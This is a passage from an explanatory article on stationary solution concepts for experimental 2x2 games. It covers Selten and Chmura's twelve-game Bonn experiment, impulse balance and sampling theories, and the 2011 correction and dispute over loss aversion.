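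It seems reasonable that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so this sensitivity may be an advantage. But it also makes a value of λ meaningless without the payoff units. Someone who rewrites an experiment's payoffs in cents instead of euros must divide λ by 100 to keep the same prediction. Similarly, a value estimated in one laboratory applies in another only if a point is worth about the same to the subjects there.

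Adding a constant to both of player 1's payoffs in one column leaves the difference between them unchanged, so quantal response makes the same predictions for games 1 and 7, as Nash equilibrium and action sampling do.

McKelvey and Palfrey's theory does not determine λ from the payoffs, and researchers commonly fit it separately to each game. Selten and Chmura object that a two-by-two game has only two frequencies to predict, so a parameter fitted to each game does, in their words, "half the job". In game 1, for example, changing λ moves the prediction along a curve, so a researcher free to choose any λ can fit the data well whenever the curve passes near them. Selten and Chmura instead treated λ as a constant of human behaviour, the same in all twelve games, which made quantal response comparable with theories that have at most one parameter. But people may well be more precise in some games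 than in others, and a single λ cannot capture that.

#### Mistakes about payoffs and mistakes about opponents

Taken literally, quantal response requires as much knowledge as Nash equilibrium. Players must know exactly how often their opponents choose each action, mistakes included, yet be unable to act on that knowledge reliably. Selten and Chmura note that a player could instead estimate each action's expected payoff by averaging the payoffs she has received from it. She would then need to see only her own payoffs, not the payoff table or her opponents' choices.

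The concept also does not specify where the noise comes from. The mistakes may be slips of attention, or each player may have private reasons, missing from the payoff table, to prefer an action. In action sampling, the noise comes from the randomness of the sample, and once n is fixed the payoffs of the game determine how large it is. At the Nash frequencies of game 1, logit players would split evenly between U and D for any λ, because the two earn the same. Action samplers with n = 12 would choose U about 70% of the time, because most samples of twelve contain at most one R.

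Osawa combines sampling noise with logit noise. An agent observes k opponents, works out what each action would earn against them, and then chooses by the logit rule. As the logit noise shrinks to nothing, the agent best-replies to the sample, as in action sampling. As k grows without limit, the agent behaves as in ordinary quantal response. Osawa proves that, for large samples, sampling error works like a small bonus added to the payoffs of actions whose estimated payoffs vary most relative to the alternatives. In game 1, where most player 1s choose D, the bonus goes to U. Small samples therefore shift behaviour in a particular direction as well as blurring it around the quantal response prediction.

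### Impulse balance

Impulse balance comes from learning direction theory, which Selten developed with several co-authors from the 1980s onwards. His example is an archer who aims at a tree trunk. If the arrow passes to the right, the archer aims further left next time, and if it passes to the left, further right. The archer learns from each miss which direction would have been better, and adjusts without calculating the best aim.

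The theory suits repeated choices of a quantity, such as a bid. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the bid, a winner who learns that a lower bid would also have won feels a pull downwards. A bidder who loses to a price they would have been willing to pay feels a pull upwards. Selten called these pulls impulses. The theory predicts only that people tend to move in the direction of the last impulse. Selten, Klaus Abbink and Ricarda Cox turned this into a numerical prediction by assuming, without modelling the learning, that behaviour settles where the expected upward impulses equal the expected downward ones.

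Player 1's actions, U and D, have no natural order, so Selten and Chmura treat the probability of U as the quantity she adjusts up or down. If she plays U when D would have given a higher payoff, she receives an impulse towards D, and vice versa. The size of the impulse is the payoff she missed. She receives no impulse if she chooses the better action.

Impulse learning differs from reinforcement learning, the type of model that Erev and Roth used. A reinforcement learner who plays D in game 1 and earns 9 points becomes more likely to play D again, because 9 is a good payoff. An impulse learner who earns the same 9 notices that U would have earned her 10, and becomes slightly more likely to play U. She must therefore know her own payoffs and see the opponent's choice, so impulse balance needs the same information as action sampling.

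#### Counting losses twice

Selten and Chmura also assume that losses weigh twice as much as gains. Loss aversion is a standard part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. No payoff in the twelve games is negative, so Selten and Chmura needed a point below which a payoff counts as a loss. They used the security level, the highest payoff a player can guarantee by always playing the same action. In game 1, U can pay player 1 as little as 0 and D never pays less than 9, so her security level is 9. For player 2, both L and R can pay as little as 8, so her security level is 8. In these games the security level is always the player's second-lowest payoff, or the lowest if it appears twice.

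According to Selten and Chmura, a player who earns less than she could have guaranteed herself has two reasons for regret, because the other action would have paid more and she has taken an avoidable loss. At UR in game 1, player 1 earns 0. She misses the 10 points that D would have paid and falls 9 points below her security level, so her impulse towards D is 10 + 9 = 19. At DL she earns 9. U would have paid 1 point more, and she has no loss, so her impulse towards U is 1.

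An equivalent method is to keep payoffs up to the security level as they are and halve whatever exceeds it. Game 1 then becomes:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9.5, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **D** | 9, 8.5 | 9.5, 8 |

The payoff differences in the transformed game, marked with a star, are cL\* = 0.5, cR\* = 9.5, dU\* = 5 and dD\* = 0.5. Player 1's impulses are now 9.5 and 0.5, half of what they were but still in the ratio 19 to 1. The balance depends only on ratios, so the two methods agree. Player 2 never gets less than 8 in game 1, so the transformation halves both of her payoff differences and leaves their ratio unchanged.

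The double weight on losses is also an assumption. In their 2011 reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg defend it as part of the theory because it follows from the two reasons for regret and they did not estimate it from data. This is a fair distinction, but the argument shows only that a loss should weigh more than a missed gain, not that the two reasons should weigh the same. In 2011 the two sides mainly disputed whether the doubling accounts for the concept's good fit.

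#### The balance equations

Player 1 receives an impulse from U to D when the outcome is UR, and from D to U when it is DL. Player 2 receives an impulse from L to R at UL, and from R to L at DR. In impulse balance equilibrium, the two expected impulses are equal for each player:

p(1 − q)cR\* = (1 − p)q·cL\* and p·q·dU\* = (1 − p)(1 − q)dD\*.

To solve these equations, let u = p/(1 − p) and v = q/(1 − q) be the odds of U and of L. Let c = cL\*/cR\* and d = dU\*/dD\*. Dividing the first equation by (1 − p)(1 − q)cR\* gives u = c·v. Dividing the second by (1 − p)(1 − q)dD\* gives u·v·d = 1. Substituting the first result into the second gives c·d·v² = 1, so v = 1/√(cd) and u = √(c/d). Turning the odds back into probabilities,

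p = √c / (√c + √d) and q = 1 / (1 + √(cd)).

In game 1, c = 0.5/9.5 = 1/19 and d = 5/0.5 = 10, so the prediction is (p, q) ≈ (0.068, 0.580). With the original payoffs, c would be 1/10 and d still 10, and the prediction would be (0.091, 0.500). In this game, doubling losses makes player 1 play U slightly less often, which leads player 2 to play L more often.

Selten and Chmura value the explicit formulas because theorists could use them as easily as the Nash formulas. The equations for quantal response and the two kinds of sampling generally have to be solved by computer.

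The first balance equation also shows how this player differs from a maximiser. Rearranged, it reads

p/(1 − p) = q·cL\* / ((1 − q)cR\*).

The right-hand side is the ratio of U's average gain over D to its average loss. A maximiser would always play U if this ratio were above 1 and never if it were below 1. An impulse-balance player plays U and D in that ratio. Suppose she earns 1 point for guessing which of two buttons a machine will light, and nothing for a wrong guess, and the machine lights the left button 70% of the time. Under the equation, she also chooses left 70% of the time. She guesses correctly in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of rounds, but could reach 70% by always choosing left, so impulse balance is poor advice. People in experiments do sometimes behave this way, though, and psychologists have studied the pattern since the 1950s under the name probability matching.

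Selten and Chmura gave only an informal argument that play moves towards the balance. Chmura and colleagues later proposed a learning rule called impulse matching, in which a player keeps a running total of impulses towards each action and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. They had to change the definition of an impulse slightly, so that one arises towards the better action in every round, whether or not the player chose that action. If opponents choose L with frequency q, the totals for U and D grow in the ratio q·cL\* to (1 − q)cR\*. A player who divides her choices in that ratio satisfies the balance equation above, so the learning rule comes to rest at the equilibrium.

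Impulse balance responds to the change that turns game 1 into game 7. Adding 4 points to player 1's payoffs in column R leaves her security level at 9 but makes UR a smaller loss, since she now gets 4 points there instead of 0. Her impulses become 0.5 and 7.5. Adding 4 points to player 2's payoffs in row U raises her security level from 8 to 9, because L now gives her at least 9. The 8 points at DR, which used to equal her security level, are now a loss, and player 2's value of d falls from 10 to 5. The prediction moves from (0.068, 0.580) to (0.104, 0.634), whereas Nash equilibrium, action sampling and quantal response predict no change. Payoff sampling with six trials predicts less U in game 7 than in game 1, so the two games also distinguish it from impulse balance.

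### A player's own payoffs come back in

Doubling player 1's payoff at UL in game 1 from 10 to 20 leaves her Nash probability of U at 1/11, but all four other concepts predict that she will play U more. An action sampler with n = 12 must see eleven L's in her sample to choose U before the change, but only six after it. For a logit player, the larger payoff makes U a better action on average at any given q. For an impulse-balance player, the payoff she misses by playing D against L becomes eleven times as large. Player 2 now meets U more often and plays L less often under all four concepts.

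Selten and Chmura prove that if one of a player's payoffs rises in a completely mixed two-by-two game, with everything else fixed and the game still completely mixed, the equilibrium probability of the action that earns it increases under quantal response and impulse balance. Under the two sampling concepts, that probability never falls, and it increases if the change in payoff is large enough. This fits the pattern that Ochs found in 1995. Because all four concepts predict the same direction, an experiment can separate them only by the size of the effect.

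The four concepts also differ in how far they depart from Nash equilibrium's idea of a rational player. In their 2011 reply, Selten and Chmura stress that impulse balance is the only one of the five concepts, counting Nash equilibrium, without optimisation. In the others, players try to choose what is best by some standard, though that standard may be a small sample and they may not always succeed. The last two columns of the table give (p, q) in game 1 and in the version with 20 points at UL.

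| Concept | What the player optimises against | Free parameter | Own payoffs matter | Game 1 | UL pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Opponents' true frequencies | None | No | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.091, 0.476) |
| Payoff sampling, n = 6 | Payoffs from her own trials | n | Yes, in steps | (0.071, 0.643) | (0.195, 0.272) |
| Action sampling, n = 12 | A sample of opponents' choices | n | Yes, in steps | (0.090, 0.704) | (0.180, 0.335) |
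| Quantal response, λ = 1.05 | Opponents' true frequencies, with errors | λ | Yes | (0.042, 0.638) | (0.130, 0.390) |
| Impulse balance | Nothing | None, with losses counted double | Yes | (0.068, 0.580) | (0.194, 0.294) |

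## The experiment of Selten and Chmura

The four alternatives to Nash equilibrium all predict that players respond to their own payoffs, and their predictions for game 1 are fairly close together. An experiment that can distinguish them needs games with quite different payoffs and enough independent groups to tell a wrong prediction from an unlucky sample. Selten and Chmura ran twelve games with 108 groups.

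### What the subjects did

The subjects were 864 students of the University of Bonn, most of them in economics or law, in 54 sessions of 16. Each session used one game, and each person took part in only one session. Half the subjects were player 1s and half were player 2s, and they kept their role for all 200 rounds. They knew both players' payoffs. They sat in separate cubicles and chose with a mouse click, with no time limit. After each round they saw the opponent's choice, the payoff, the round number and their own total so far. They were not allowed to talk or take notes.

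According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, where Selten lectured on the experiment, subjects in both roles clicked either A or B and looked at a table with the fields AA, AB, BA and BB. The example on the Lindau page has the payoffs of game 4.

Each subject received 5 euros for coming and 1.6 cents per point. Sessions lasted one and a half to two hours, and subjects earned about 24 euros on average. About 19 euros of this came from the game, or roughly six points a round. This is decent pay for a student, but a single mistake cost very little. In game 1, the Nash mixture raises player 1's guarantee by 0.09 points a round, which adds up to 18 points, or 29 cents, over 200 rounds.

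Opponents changed at random from round to round, but only within a group of four player 1s and four player 2s, so each subject had four opponents and met each of them about fifty times. Each session contained two such groups, and the subjects did not know this. Selten and Chmura write that they "did not lie" to the subjects, but gave them the impression that they would interact, directly or indirectly, with all 15 others in the room. This probably helped the experiment, because people who think they face many opponents have less reason to try to influence or outguess particular ones.

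The subjects were divided into small groups to provide more independent observations. People who play each other influence each other's choices, so the 172,800 choices amount to only 108 independent observations, one for each group. Each of the six constant-sum games had twelve groups, and each of the other six games had six.

Earlier experiments were usually shorter, and their subjects often played several games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey ran 40 rounds in 2003, which Selten and Chmura thought too few for the effects of early play to fade. Binmore and his co-authors ran 150 rounds, but each subject played seven games, two of them for practice, and only one was a completely mixed two-by-two game. Subjects who play several games may carry habits from one to the next, which would make the data from different games dependent.

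Selten and Chmura studied populations, and they expected fixed pairs to behave differently. Someone who plays the same opponent a hundred times will worry about being predictable, which may push both players towards minimax. As possible evidence they cite O'Neill's card game and a study of tennis serves at Wimbledon by Mark Walker and John Wooders. But the fixed pairs that Erev and colleagues observed for 500 rounds did not fit equilibrium well either, so the difference may be smaller than Selten and Chmura supposed.

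### Twelve games in six pairs

Before the main experiment, Selten and Chmura ran pilots with two other games, one of which resembled the game that Ochs had used. Subjects who had played that game often reported in questionnaires that they had tried to cooperate. Even failed attempts at cooperation could shift the choice frequencies, and none of the five concepts accounts for such attempts. Selten and Chmura therefore built their main set around constant-sum games, in which players cannot gain by cooperating. They sensibly left the pilots out of the comparison, because they had developed action sampling and impulse balance partly to account for the pilot results, and a theory naturally fits the data that suggested it.

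Selten and Chmura chose the six constant-sum games by the position of their Nash equilibria. All six have p below one half and q above it. This loses no generality, because swapping the rows, the columns or the players' roles puts any completely mixed two-by-two game in this form. They spread the equilibria widely over this region but deliberately placed only one, that of game 6, near the middle, where the theories' predictions hardly differ.

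In every game, each player's payoff differences also add up to 11, as Selten and Chmura point out in the 2005 version of their paper. In game 1, for example, cL + cR = 1 + 10. All the Nash probabilities are therefore multiples of 1/11, and an action sampler with ten or fewer observations can never draw a sample that leaves her indifferent.

Each constant-sum game has a partner that is not constant-sum. Selten and Chmura made each partner the way they made game 7 from game 1, by adding the same number of points to player 1's payoffs in column R and to player 2's payoffs in row U. The table below follows the list of payoffs for all twelve games in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2012).

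| Game | UL | UR | DL | DR | Points added | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 8 | 0, 18 | 9, 9 | 10, 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 9, 4 | 0, 13 | 6, 7 | 8, 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8, 6 | 0, 14 | 7, 7 | 10, 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 7, 4 | 0, 11 | 5, 6 | 9, 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 7, 2 | 0, 9 | 4, 5 | 8, 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 6 | 7, 1 | 1, 7 | 3, 5 | 8, 0 | 2 | 12 |

Game 7, with its 4 added points, has these payoffs:

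| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
| **D** | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

Nash equilibrium, action sampling and quantal response must predict the same frequencies for both games in a pair, because the two games have the same payoff differences. Payoff sampling and impulse balance predict different frequencies in all six pairs.

The change also makes cooperation possible. In game 1 the payoffs in every cell add up to 18. In game 7 they add up to 22 at UL and 18 at DL, and both players earn more at UL than at DL. Player 1 therefore has a reason to try U in the hope of cooperation, although player 2 earns even more by answering U with R.

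### The measure of fit

In each group the four player 1s made 800 choices between them, and so did the four player 2s. Let f be the share of U among the player 1s' choices and g the share of L among the player 2s' choices. If a theory predicts (p, q), its squared distance from that group is

(f − p)² + (g − q)².

The mean squared distance for a game, Q, is the squared distance from the prediction, averaged over all groups that played the game. It has two parts, Q = S + T. The sampling variance, S, is the average squared distance of the groups from their own mean. The error due to the theory, T, is the squared distance of that mean from the prediction. The two parts add up exactly to Q because the groups' deviations from their mean sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel.

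In game 1, the average group chose (0.079, 0.690) and the Nash prediction is (0.091, 0.909). Hence

T = (0.079 − 0.091)² + (0.690 − 0.909)² ≈ 0.0481.

The sampling variance S is 0.0091, so Q is 0.0572. Since S is the same for every theory, no theory can have a Q below 0.0091 in this game.

Selten and Chmura suppose that people learn in complicated ways that differ from person to person, and they ask only whether a stationary concept predicts the resulting frequencies. They do not claim that anybody used the same mixture for 200 rounds, or that all players in a role behaved alike.

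For the overall score, they average Q over the twelve games with equal weight, although the constant-sum games had twice as many groups. Squaring the errors makes a miss of 0.2 count four times as much as a miss of 0.1, so the most lopsided games determine much of the result.

### What the subjects chose

The table shows the observed frequencies, averaged over groups, beside the Nash prediction that the two games in each pair share.

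| Games | Nash equilibrium | Observed, constant-sum game | Observed, partner game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.079, 0.690) | (0.141, 0.564) |
| 2 and 8 | (0.182, 0.727) | (0.217, 0.527) | (0.250, 0.586) |
| 3 and 9 | (0.273, 0.909) | (0.163, 0.793) | (0.254, 0.827) |
| 4 and 10 | (0.364, 0.818) | (0.286, 0.736) | (0.366, 0.699) |
| 5 and 11 | (0.364, 0.727) | (0.327, 0.664) | (0.331, 0.652) |
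| 6 and 12 | (0.455, 0.636) | (0.445, 0.596) | (0.439, 0.604) |

For game 3, the 2008 article prints 0.198 as the frequency of U. The 2005 version and the later paper by Chmura and colleagues both have 0.163, which also agrees better with the published distances.

In all twelve games, player 2s chose L less often than Nash equilibrium predicts. Player 1s were sometimes very close to the prediction. In game 1, they chose U 7.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 9.1%. Nearly all of the prediction error in that game comes from player 2s, who chose L 69% of the time instead of the predicted 91%.

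Player 2s in game 1 lost very little by playing R in 31% of rounds. When player 1s choose U 7.9% of the time, L earns player 2 an average of 8.92 points and R earns 8.79, so the average player 2 lost about 8 points, or 13 cents, over the whole session. Player 1s had much more to lose by playing U, which earned them 2.4 points less than D on average, and they rarely chose it. Players who avoid mistakes that lose many points but make ones that lose few would behave much like this, so the data are closer to sensible play than to the Nash frequencies.

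Nash equilibrium does worst in game 7. Its prediction is (0.091, 0.909) and the observed frequencies are (0.141, 0.564), which gives a T of about 0.12. Predicting that everyone chooses each action half the time is only slightly worse, with a T of 0.13. In game 6, the equilibrium's T is below 0.002. The error of Nash equilibrium generally grows with the distance of the equilibrium from an even split, as Erev, Roth and Slonim found in their games, although game 2 has a larger error than the more lopsided game 3.

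The straight-line distance between the observed points for games 1 and 7 is 0.14, whereas chance variation between groups would typically produce only about 0.03. A theory that predicts the same play in both games must therefore miss at least one of them by 0.07 or more. This applies to Nash equilibrium, action sampling and quantal response, whatever parameters they use.

Player 1s chose U more often in the partner game in five of the six pairs. Impulse balance predicts an increase in all six. The published payoff-sampling predictions are also right about the direction in five pairs, but wrong for games 1 and 7, the pair with the clearest difference. Both concepts predict that player 2s choose L more often in game 7 than in game 1, but they chose it much less often.

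Attempts at cooperation might explain some of this. In game 7, player 1s chose U nearly twice as often as in game 1, although choosing U now lost them 3.8 points on average. If some of them were trying to reach UL, where both players do better than at DL, player 2s had an even better reason to choose R and collect 22 points. This is a guess, since Selten and Chmura report such attempts only for the pilot game. If it is right, it would be a problem for all five concepts.

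### The published ranking

Selten and Chmura ranked the concepts, from best to worst, as impulse balance, payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. Averaging the distances that they published for the separate games gives these scores:

| Concept | Constant-sum games | Partner games | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 0.0101 | 0.0092 | 0.0096 |
| Payoff sampling, n = 6 | 0.0073 | 0.0130 | 0.0101 |
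| Action sampling, n = 7 | 0.0095 | 0.0142 | 0.0118 |
| Quantal response, λ = 8.84 | 0.0242 | 0.0311 | 0.0276 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.0289 | 0.0350 | 0.0320 |
| Sampling variance | 0.0062 | 0.0057 | 0.0059 |

After subtracting the sampling variance, the average squared error is 0.026 for Nash equilibrium and less than 0.004 for impulse balance. The Nash prediction typically lies 0.16 from the observed point, and the impulse balance prediction 0.06. More than half of impulse balance's total score comes from variation between groups, which no theory could remove.

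The gap between Nash equilibrium and the three leading concepts is large, and it does not depend on game 7. That game supplies about a third of the total for Nash equilibrium, but without it the average for Nash equilibrium is still more than twice that of impulse balance. The order among the leading three is much less secure. Impulse balance comes first partly because every game has equal weight. If every group had equal weight, the constant-sum games would count double, and payoff sampling would come first with 0.0092 against 0.0098 for impulse balance.

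The three leading concepts also make similar predictions, though they describe quite different ways of choosing. Selten and Chmura found this hard to understand and thought it might be peculiar to their games. They wanted new experiments that could distinguish the three concepts better.

#### The significance tests

Selten and Chmura compared the concepts two at a time with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each of the 108 groups, they calculated the difference between the two theories' squared distances from that group's frequencies. They then ranked the differences by size and added up the ranks of the groups in which one theory did better. If the theories were equally good, this sum would be about half the total of all ranks. Large differences have high ranks, so games near the middle, where all predictions are similar, have little influence.

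On all 108 groups, the test found no significant difference between impulse balance and payoff sampling, or between payoff sampling and action sampling, so payoff sampling might belong in first, second or third place. The test supported the order of the other four concepts. Impulse balance and the two sampling concepts each did significantly better than both quantal response and Nash equilibrium, at the 1% level or better. This was also true when Selten and Chmura tested the constant-sum games and their non-constant-sum counterparts separately.

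Impulse balance did significantly better than payoff sampling in the partner games and significantly worse in the constant-sum games. The two concepts tie overall because these differences offset each other, so which one looks better depends on the mix of games. Selten and Chmura do not explain the pattern.

Quantal response also fit the data significantly better than Nash equilibrium, although their predictions were almost the same. In game 1, quantal response predicted (0.070, 0.882) and Nash equilibrium predicted (0.091, 0.909). The improvement was significant because quantal response was consistently a little closer to the data across groups. Selten and Chmura call the difference statistically significant but unimportant in substance.

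#### Early and late rounds

A stationary concept should describe play after people have finished learning, so Selten and Chmura tested the concepts separately on the first and second hundred rounds. Impulse balance fit equally well in both halves. The other four concepts, including Nash equilibrium, fit better in the second half, where payoff sampling moved slightly ahead of impulse balance. That lead was not significant, and the ranking otherwise stayed the same.

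Selten and Chmura also drew the smallest region that contains all five predictions for a game. In the first half, the observed frequencies were outside this region in every game except game 4. In the second half, they were inside it in five games, including game 4, and closer to it in the other seven. People were evidently still learning during the first hundred rounds. Selten and Chmura thought that play was near a stationary state by the end but that nobody could be sure it had reached one. We can't tell from their data which concept play would have approached if it had gone on for longer.

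There was also some regular movement that the averages don't show. Xu and colleagues followed the frequencies in each group from round to round and counted how often they circled the Nash equilibrium. The average group completed about ten net cycles in the 200 rounds of game 6 and about three in game 1. Neither the number nor the size of the cycles differed significantly between the first and second hundred rounds, so the groups kept moving even where the average frequencies had settled down.

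#### Game 9

In game 9, quantal response and Nash equilibrium came slightly closer to the data than the other three concepts. The observed frequencies were (0.254, 0.827). Q was 0.0192 for quantal response, 0.0212 for Nash equilibrium, 0.0224 for impulse balance, 0.0276 for payoff sampling and 0.0332 for action sampling.

Selten and Chmura attribute this to chance, because the six groups in game 9 differed from each other far more than in any other game. The sampling variance was 0.0141, more than twice the average for the twelve games. With this variance and only six groups, the observed average would typically lie about 0.05 from the average of a very large number of groups. Chance could easily explain the small gap between Nash equilibrium and impulse balance. It is a less convincing explanation for the failure of action sampling, whose prediction of (0.137, 0.753) is 0.14 away from the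 observed point.

### Figures that were wrong

Computational errors affected the published ranking, mainly through two fitted values. The value of λ should have been 1.05, not 8.84, and the action sample size should have been 12, not 7. In their 2011 reply, Selten and Chmura accept the corrections and write that they deeply regret the mistakes.

The error in λ mattered most because it made quantal response almost coincide with Nash equilibrium. In 2008, Selten and Chmura suggested that λ was so high because a single value had to fit many different games. With λ at 1.05, the mean squared distance of quantal response in game 1 falls from 0.0460 to about 0.013, which is lower than that of impulse balance. These two numbers do not affect the observed frequencies, the design or the poor fit of Nash equilibrium, but they do affect the order of the other four concepts, which fit about equally well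 in the corrected analysis by Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*.

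## The correction of 2011 and the dispute over loss aversion

The article on the twelve games appeared in June 2008, and by November its critics, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, were presenting a recalculation. They published it in 2009 as a working paper, *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'*. The final version, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, came out in the *American Economic Review* in April 2011, followed directly by a reply from Selten, Chmura and Sebastian Goerg. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Selten had devised impulse balance and action sampling, and Goeree had worked for years on quantal response, which had come fourth out of five in 2008.

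### The corrected figures

The recalculation lowered the best-fitting λ for quantal response equilibrium from 8.84 to 1.05 and raised the best-fitting sample size for action sampling to 12. The sample size for payoff sampling stayed at six, and its predictions barely changed. The old quantal response predictions do solve the equations for λ = 8.84, so the error was in the search for the best λ.

The table shows the old and new predictions of quantal response and action sampling, which are the same for both games of a pair.

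| Games | Quantal response, λ = 8.84 | Quantal response, λ = 1.05 | Action sampling, n = 7 | Action sampling, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | (0.070, 0.882) | (0.042, 0.638) | (0.057, 0.664) | (0.090, 0.705) |
| 2 and 8 | (0.172, 0.711) | (0.154, 0.580) | (0.185, 0.619) | (0.193, 0.584) |
| 3 and 9 | (0.250, 0.898) | (0.168, 0.770) | (0.137, 0.753) | (0.208, 0.774) |
| 4 and 10 | (0.348, 0.812) | (0.276, 0.734) | (0.286, 0.679) | (0.302, 0.719) |
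| 5 and 11 | (0.354, 0.721) | (0.307, 0.657) | (0.286, 0.679) | (0.329, 0.643) |
| 6 and 12 | (0.449, 0.634) | (0.417, 0.607) | (0.448, 0.613) | (0.426, 0.596) |

The change in λ matters most for player 2, whose predicted frequency of L in the old figures was close to Nash equilibrium. In game 7, where the subjects' choice frequencies were (0.141, 0.564), the mean squared distance of quantal response falls from 0.108 to about 0.017. Action sampling improves less. Its predictions for games 4 and 5 were identical with a sample of seven observations but differ with twelve. It also now fits game 9 better than Nash equilibrium does, so in every game at least one procedural concept fits better than Nash equilibrium.

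Comparing the corrected predictions with the observed frequencies gives roughly these mean squared distances:

| Concept | Constant-sum games | Partner games | All twelve | All twelve, as published in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Action sampling | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Payoff sampling | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Quantal response | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
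| Nash equilibrium | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Once the 0.006 that comes from variation between groups is subtracted, the typical prediction of the four alternatives lies 0.06 or 0.07 from the observed point, compared with 0.16 for Nash equilibrium. Brunner and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and that the other four fit about equally well, which surprises them because the models are so different.

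The corrected results therefore still show that Nash equilibrium fails, but they no longer support Selten and Chmura's claim that the three newer concepts are far better than quantal response, a result they had singled out as remarkable.

### Are the four really level?

In their reply, Selten and Chmura argue that "about equally well" is too strong. Brunner and colleagues had objected to the Wilcoxon test's assumptions about the distribution of the data, so Selten and Chmura used the Fisher-Pitman permutation test for paired replicates.

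This test uses the same 108 differences as the Wilcoxon test, but with their actual sizes instead of their ranks. If the theories were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. A computer therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often their total is at least as lopsided as the real one.

All four alternatives did significantly better than Nash equilibrium, at the 1% level or better, overall and in both types of game. The disputed comparisons are with quantal response. The table gives the significance level at which each concept did better than quantal response.

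| Concept | All 108 groups | 72 constant-sum groups | 36 partner groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff sampling | 5% | 0.1% | not significant |
| Action sampling | 10% | not significant | not significant |
| Impulse balance | not significant | not significant | 0.1% |

No comparison favours quantal response over impulse balance or either of the two sampling concepts. Selten and Chmura describe the result as "clearly in favor of" the sampling concepts, and add that impulse balance, which has no fitted parameter, does at least as well as quantal response.

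"Clearly" seems too strong. Action sampling's lead is significant only at the 10% level, and with six pairs of alternatives to compare, one such result could easily be luck. The evidence for payoff sampling's lead is stronger, but that lead comes from the constant-sum games, which supplied two thirds of the groups. About nine tenths of its advantage there comes from games 1 and 2. In the other four constant-sum games, the predictions of payoff sampling and quantal response differ by at most 0.016, and chance alone would typically move the average of twelve groups by about 0.02.

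The gap is also very small. Over the twelve games, payoff sampling beats quantal response by less than 0.001 in mean squared distance. In 2008 Selten and Chmura dismissed the larger gap of 0.004 between quantal response and Nash equilibrium as unimportant. By that standard, the four concepts perform equally well.

This difficulty is common when researchers compare several behavioural models. In *Model Selection Accuracy in Behavioral Game Theory*, Healy and Park simulated play in one-shot games using known models, then tested whether model selection could identify which one had produced the data. When they compared many models, some could make identical predictions, so it was impossible to pick a single winner. Comparing only two models largely avoided this problem, but a standard method, testing each model on data not used to fit it, still sometimes missed the true one.

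### Loss aversion

The other criticism in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* is that impulse balance gives losses double weight and its rivals do not. If impulse balance fits the data better, the reason might be loss aversion rather than the balancing of impulses. Brunner and colleagues checked this on older experiments by adding loss aversion to the other concepts.

Their main case was one matching pennies game, the fourth game in the 2003 experiment of Goeree, Holt and Palfrey. Impulse balance fits this game much better than the other four concepts when it alone includes loss aversion. Once the others include it too, quantal response, payoff sampling and action sampling all fit slightly better than impulse balance. They concluded that the other non-Nash concepts outperform impulse balance when all of them include loss aversion.

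One game is weak evidence for that conclusion. It has only two frequencies to predict, and each of the three concepts that overtook impulse balance had a parameter fitted to that game, while impulse balance had no free parameter. A slight lead for those three is about what one would expect even if the concepts were equally good.

Selten and Chmura answer that if loss aversion improved the fit of the other concepts in general, it should do so on the Bonn data, and mostly it doesn't. Nash equilibrium and both sampling concepts fit significantly worse when applied to the transformed games, in which gains above the security level count half. The fit of quantal response doesn't change significantly over all games, but it is better without loss aversion in the constant-sum games and better with it in the partner games.

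#### Why the same change helps one concept and hurts another

In Game 1, doubling losses moves the Nash and action-sampling predictions of q away from the observed play and the impulse balance prediction towards it. The doubling makes UR worse for player 1, so the ratio of her forgone payoff at DL to that at UR goes from 1:10 to 1:19. She is then indifferent between U and D only if player 2 plays L more often, and the Nash value of q rises from 0.909 to 0.950. Subjects played L 69% of the time, so the Nash value, already too high, is now further off. The action-sampling prediction with n = 12 moves from (0.090, 0.705), where q was almost exactly right, to (0.069, 0.800). Impulse balance predicts a q of 0.500 without the doubling, which is much too low, and 0.580 with it.

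When losses are counted once, the observed frequency of L is above the impulse balance prediction and below the Nash prediction in all twelve games. Doubling the losses raises the impulse balance prediction for L in every game and the Nash prediction in all but game 12, where it is unchanged. So loss aversion corrects an error in impulse balance but adds to the error in Nash equilibrium, whose mean squared distance nearly doubles, from 0.032 to about 0.061.

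This also shows how much impulse balance depends on the doubling. Changing the weight on losses in its formulas gives these scores for the twelve games:

| Weight on losses | Mean squared distance of impulse balance |
|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 |

Without loss aversion, impulse balance would still beat Nash equilibrium but would fit about half as well as the other three alternatives. Brunner and colleagues are therefore right that doubling losses is important to its success. In 2008 Selten and Chmura argued that this transformation could not be the main reason for the good fit, because the other concepts would then have gained from it too. That doesn't follow, because a correction can be indispensable to one theory and harmful to another if the two err in opposite directions.

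The reply is right on the narrower point that loss aversion is not a general improvement. On the Bonn data, adding it to all the rivals of impulse balance does not make them better as a group. Selten and Chmura infer that something else must also contribute to the good fit of impulse balance, and they point to its lack of any optimisation. That is a possible explanation, but the comparison does not test it.

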